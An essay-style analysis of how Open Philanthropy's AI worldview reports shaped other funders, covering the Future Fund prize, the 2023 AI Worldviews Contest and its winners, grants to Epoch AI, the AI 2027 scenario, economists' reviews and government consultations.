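Cotra had moved her median to about 2040 roughly seven weeks before the prize opened. That implies a chance above 50% by 2043, higher than Beckstead's upper threshold. He acknowledged that her timelines had shortened but kept his estimate at 20%. If the fund had simply deferred to her, her update would have changed its thinking without any prize.

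His 15% for catastrophe is closer to an Open Philanthropy figure from outside the four reports. Carlsmith had raised his estimate of the risk by 2070 to more than 10%, with a 65% chance that the relevant AI would be possible by then. A commenter calculated that this puts the risk at a little over 15% if such AI is possible. Beckstead called Carlsmith's estimates reasonable but perhaps somewhat low.

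This is a clear statement by another funder that it used the reports, but it describes someone who had formed their main beliefs before using them. It is also weak evidence that the reports had influence beyond Open Philanthropy, because Beckstead was Karnofsky's colleague there when it formed its 2016 view. After the bankruptcy, he wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay any prizes.

### Open Philanthropy's own contest

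Ten days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy said it would run a successor to the Future Fund's prize, and that people could enter work they had written for the original (Schukraft, 2022, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). The contest opened the following March with six prizes worth $225,000 in total, less than half of what the Future Fund had offered for moving a single probability to its threshold.

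*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) invited essays on the Future Fund's questions about AGI by 2043 and about catastrophe. Open Philanthropy employees judged the essays, and their names were kept secret so that entrants couldn't write for one judge's tastes. Two thirds of the score was for changing a judge's beliefs and one third for clarifying the concepts.

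In 2023, after all four reports had been written, Open Philanthropy's judges still disagreed widely, with estimates of the probability of AGI by 2043 ranging from about 10% to about 45%. Beckstead had said that the Future Fund's thinking would change significantly at either of those values. The judges' estimates of the probability of catastrophe ranged from 5% to 50%. The announcement nonetheless described the published work of Cotra, Davidson, Karnofsky and Carlsmith as broadly representing the panel's views.

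One commenter wanted outside judges for the contest, arguing that Open Philanthropy's views on AI were unusual and that like-minded people tend to reinforce one another's mistakes. Schukraft replied that he shared the worry about groupthink and had considered outsiders, but that the contest aimed to change Open Philanthropy's mind, and outsiders would be worse at telling whether an essay had done so. His answer is a good one if the contest was a way of buying advice, but a poor one if it was meant to test the advice Open Philanthropy already had, because judges are likely to find arguments close to their own views easier to follow.

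### The complaint about the winners

Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest received 135 essays. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners, all of which argued for later AI or lower risk. One $50,000 first prize went to an essay arguing that if investors expected AI to bring explosive growth or extinction, they would have less reason to save, and real interest rates would be high. Rates were low, so the essay concluded that markets did not expect such AI within 30 years. The other first prize went to an essay arguing that human evolution is no evidence that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead of efforts to control them.

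Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which superforecasters had been much less worried about AI than specialists. Schukraft called the tournament the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research.

Yudkowsky later complained that anyone could have predicted the direction of these prizes. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he compared Open Philanthropy to an institution that welcomes criticism only when the critic wants more of what it already does. Schukraft had responded to a milder version of this complaint in 2023. He said the judges wanted the best challenges to their views, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were.

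That answer assumes that challenges come from sceptics. A judge who put AGI by 2043 at 10% could also have learned from a case for 50%, which the rules allowed. Hobbhahn made that sort of case, arguing for earlier dates than Cotra's, and a reader of the results listed the piece among those that had received too little discussion.

The complaint is weaker on timelines than on risk, though. Ted Sanders, who had written an essay on the 2043 question, counted five of the six winners as about risk. By that count, only the interest-rate essay, which won $50,000 of the $225,000, argued for a later date. Schukraft also said that the winning entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton", and that judges had sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. A participant in Yudkowsky's discussion added that Open Philanthropy would not have run the contest if FTX had not started one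 and then collapsed.

If the winners barely changed the judges' minds, they are unlikely to have changed the budget.

### Epoch AI

The reports' most visible financial legacy is Epoch AI, which explained Cotra's and Davidson's timeline reports to a wider audience and coded Davidson's takeoff model. *Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) launched the organisation in June 2022 with seven founding members. Epoch aimed to clarify when and how transformative AI would arrive, and to inform grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers. Davidson was one of its two advisers.

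Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $1.96 million in the month Epoch launched. In February 2023 it added $188,558 for "worldview investigations" on AI, the name of the programme that had produced the four reports. In April it gave another $6.9 million. Epoch was now doing some of the work that a few Open Philanthropy employees had once done in-house.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $25 million from Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and July 2026, and another $22.7 million in October 2026. The October sum is probably the first instalment of the $68 million renewal that Coefficient Giving has promised over three years, since it is a third of that amount. Counting the whole renewal, the total is about $93 million. Donations from everyone else add up to about $2.2 million, counting only those for which Epoch gives an amount.

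If the renewal counts towards the $1 billion or more that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year, Epoch's share is about 7%, up from about 2.4% in 2025. That is some evidence that the funder now puts more weight on measuring AI progress. But Coefficient Giving says the new money will expand Epoch's benchmarks and data collection and pay for research on the economics of AI, all of which are useful to people who don't read forecasts.

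Epoch AI was only partly a product of the reports. According to Epoch, it began as an effort to collect data on AI models, and its founders had published their study of trends in training compute before Open Philanthropy's first grant. But the reports gave Epoch part of its early agenda, and Davidson advised it and gave it a large modelling job. Epoch later supplied the best evidence against Cotra's forecast by measuring algorithmic progress at several times the rate she had assumed.

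### From Cotra's spreadsheet to AI 2027

Kokotajlo got his median of around 2030 by replacing Cotra's inputs with his own, and he thought everyone else should start from her framework too. In a comment quoted in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he compared it to climate models, which scientists prefer to extrapolating past temperatures. He argued that someone who thought data mattered more than computation could still use the framework by raising the 2020 requirement and choosing a different rate of improvement.

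Another participant remembered a 2022 talk in which Kokotajlo argued for ten-year timelines and said he was building on Cotra's work. Kokotajlo confirmed that he sees his work that way. Someone else told him his models were "obviously not building on Cotra's thing". Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could give a date of 2030 or 2050, Kokotajlo did not admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo said he thought playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure. He accepted that people often fit models to what they already believe.

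Both sides seem partly right, since the structure was Cotra's and the date came from Kokotajlo's numbers. Cotra's influence on *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in 2025, is less direct. Kokotajlo said the project grew out of an unfinished story he had written in 2021 about how AI might develop up to 2026, which had held up well. So the scenario took its form from that story, and Cotra mainly influenced how Kokotajlo, its lead author, came to think about dates.

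Shah, the researcher who had defended the technical grants, gave a more typical account of the reports' effect on researchers. He said that if he had to give a view on timelines, it would draw mostly on work descended from Cotra's biological anchors report and on newer measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. He also thought that timelines hardly matter for technical research beyond the fact that AI "could be soon".

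Shah agreed that some communities had deferred a great deal to Open Philanthropy's views. He attributed this more to its reputation for good thinking than to its money, and said people underestimate how much they defer. Zach Stein-Perlman, a reader of the 2023 contest results, worried that people would defer in this way by putting the winning essays on reading lists because a prestigious funder had picked them. He instead recommended work including Cotra's report and Davidson's takeoff report.

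### Economists

Economists were more skeptical of the growth report. A commenter on the Future Fund's prize quoted Open Philanthropy's published reviews and asked why they had not changed the mind of Beckstead, who cited the report as a reason to expect growth well over 10% a year. Ben Jones wrote that 30% growth struck him as "very unlikely". Dietrich Vollrath described the probability as "Like 0% low". Paul Gaggl thought very fast growth was possible but doubted that it would last. The two reviewers who found little to dispute were Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the Future Fund, and the forecaster Ege Erdil.

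Davidson evidently wrote the reply, since the writer referred to his own published responses. He pointed out that Jones had also called the report balanced and clear. He thought the reviews helped a reader go from fearing that the argument had missed something big to knowing that some experts disagreed, and why. That is useful to a funder, but it falls well short of persuading economists, and two of the three economists had stayed close to zero.

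Cotra described much the same disagreement to 80,000 Hours four years after the growth report came out. Some people expected AI to add 0.3 percentage points to growth and others expected growth above 1,000% a year, and years of argument had not brought their views closer together. In her view, sceptics rely on the last 150 years of steady growth and remember that people have always predicted a boom, while the other side relies on the last 10,000 years, in which growth sped up.

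She also described a panel at a New York conference where seven or eight of about ten speakers thought it more likely than not that AI would be able to do everything humans can by 2030. Eight speakers also thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. Investors and technologists had come to see early dates as reasonable, but not the consequences Davidson had argued for.

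### Governments

The best-documented connection between the reports and governments is Epoch AI, which lists consultations for Britain's science department in 2024 and 2025 and for the European Union's AI Office in 2026. The British research agency ARIA has also commissioned it to study trends in computing. Epoch AI says it does not lobby or recommend policies, but it might, for example, estimate how many developers a rule would cover if it applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

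An official who asks that question is using the quantity at the centre of Cotra's forecast, but the answer is the same whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2080. A consultation therefore does not show that a government relied on any of the four reports. Even a citation would not be enough, because officials can cite a forecast to support a rule they wanted for other reasons.

Governments also had access to forecasts before the reports existed. A participant in Yudkowsky's discussion pointed to a 2017 paper on existential risk that Finland's foreign ministry produced with researchers in Oxford. By his account, it mentioned a 50% chance of AGI before 2040. Cotra's draft, three years later, had a median of 2050.

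### How much money did the reports move elsewhere?

The Future Fund gave AI safety about $32 million before it collapsed, though some of that may not have reached the grantees. Beckstead's account suggests that the reports caused little of this giving. If a tenth of it depended on them, they accounted for about $3 million. Open Philanthropy, which funded the reports, made roughly $150 million in AI grants in 2021 and 2022, by the lower counts. If the reports raised that total by 5%, they had more than twice as large an effect on Open Philanthropy's grants as on the Future Fund's.

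Epoch's $93 million is far more, but nearly all of it comes from the same funder, so it is part of the reports' effect on that funder's mix of grants. Most of it also dates from 2026, when the funder had many other reasons to spend.

The biggest uncertainty is the effect of *AI 2027*. One participant in the discussion called it the AI safety community's most successful public output. It could have persuaded donors who never read Cotra, though nobody in that discussion named such a donor. A single $10 million donation made because of it would reverse the comparison with Open Philanthropy's own budget, but most of the credit would belong to Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who had replaced Cotra's date with a much earlier one.
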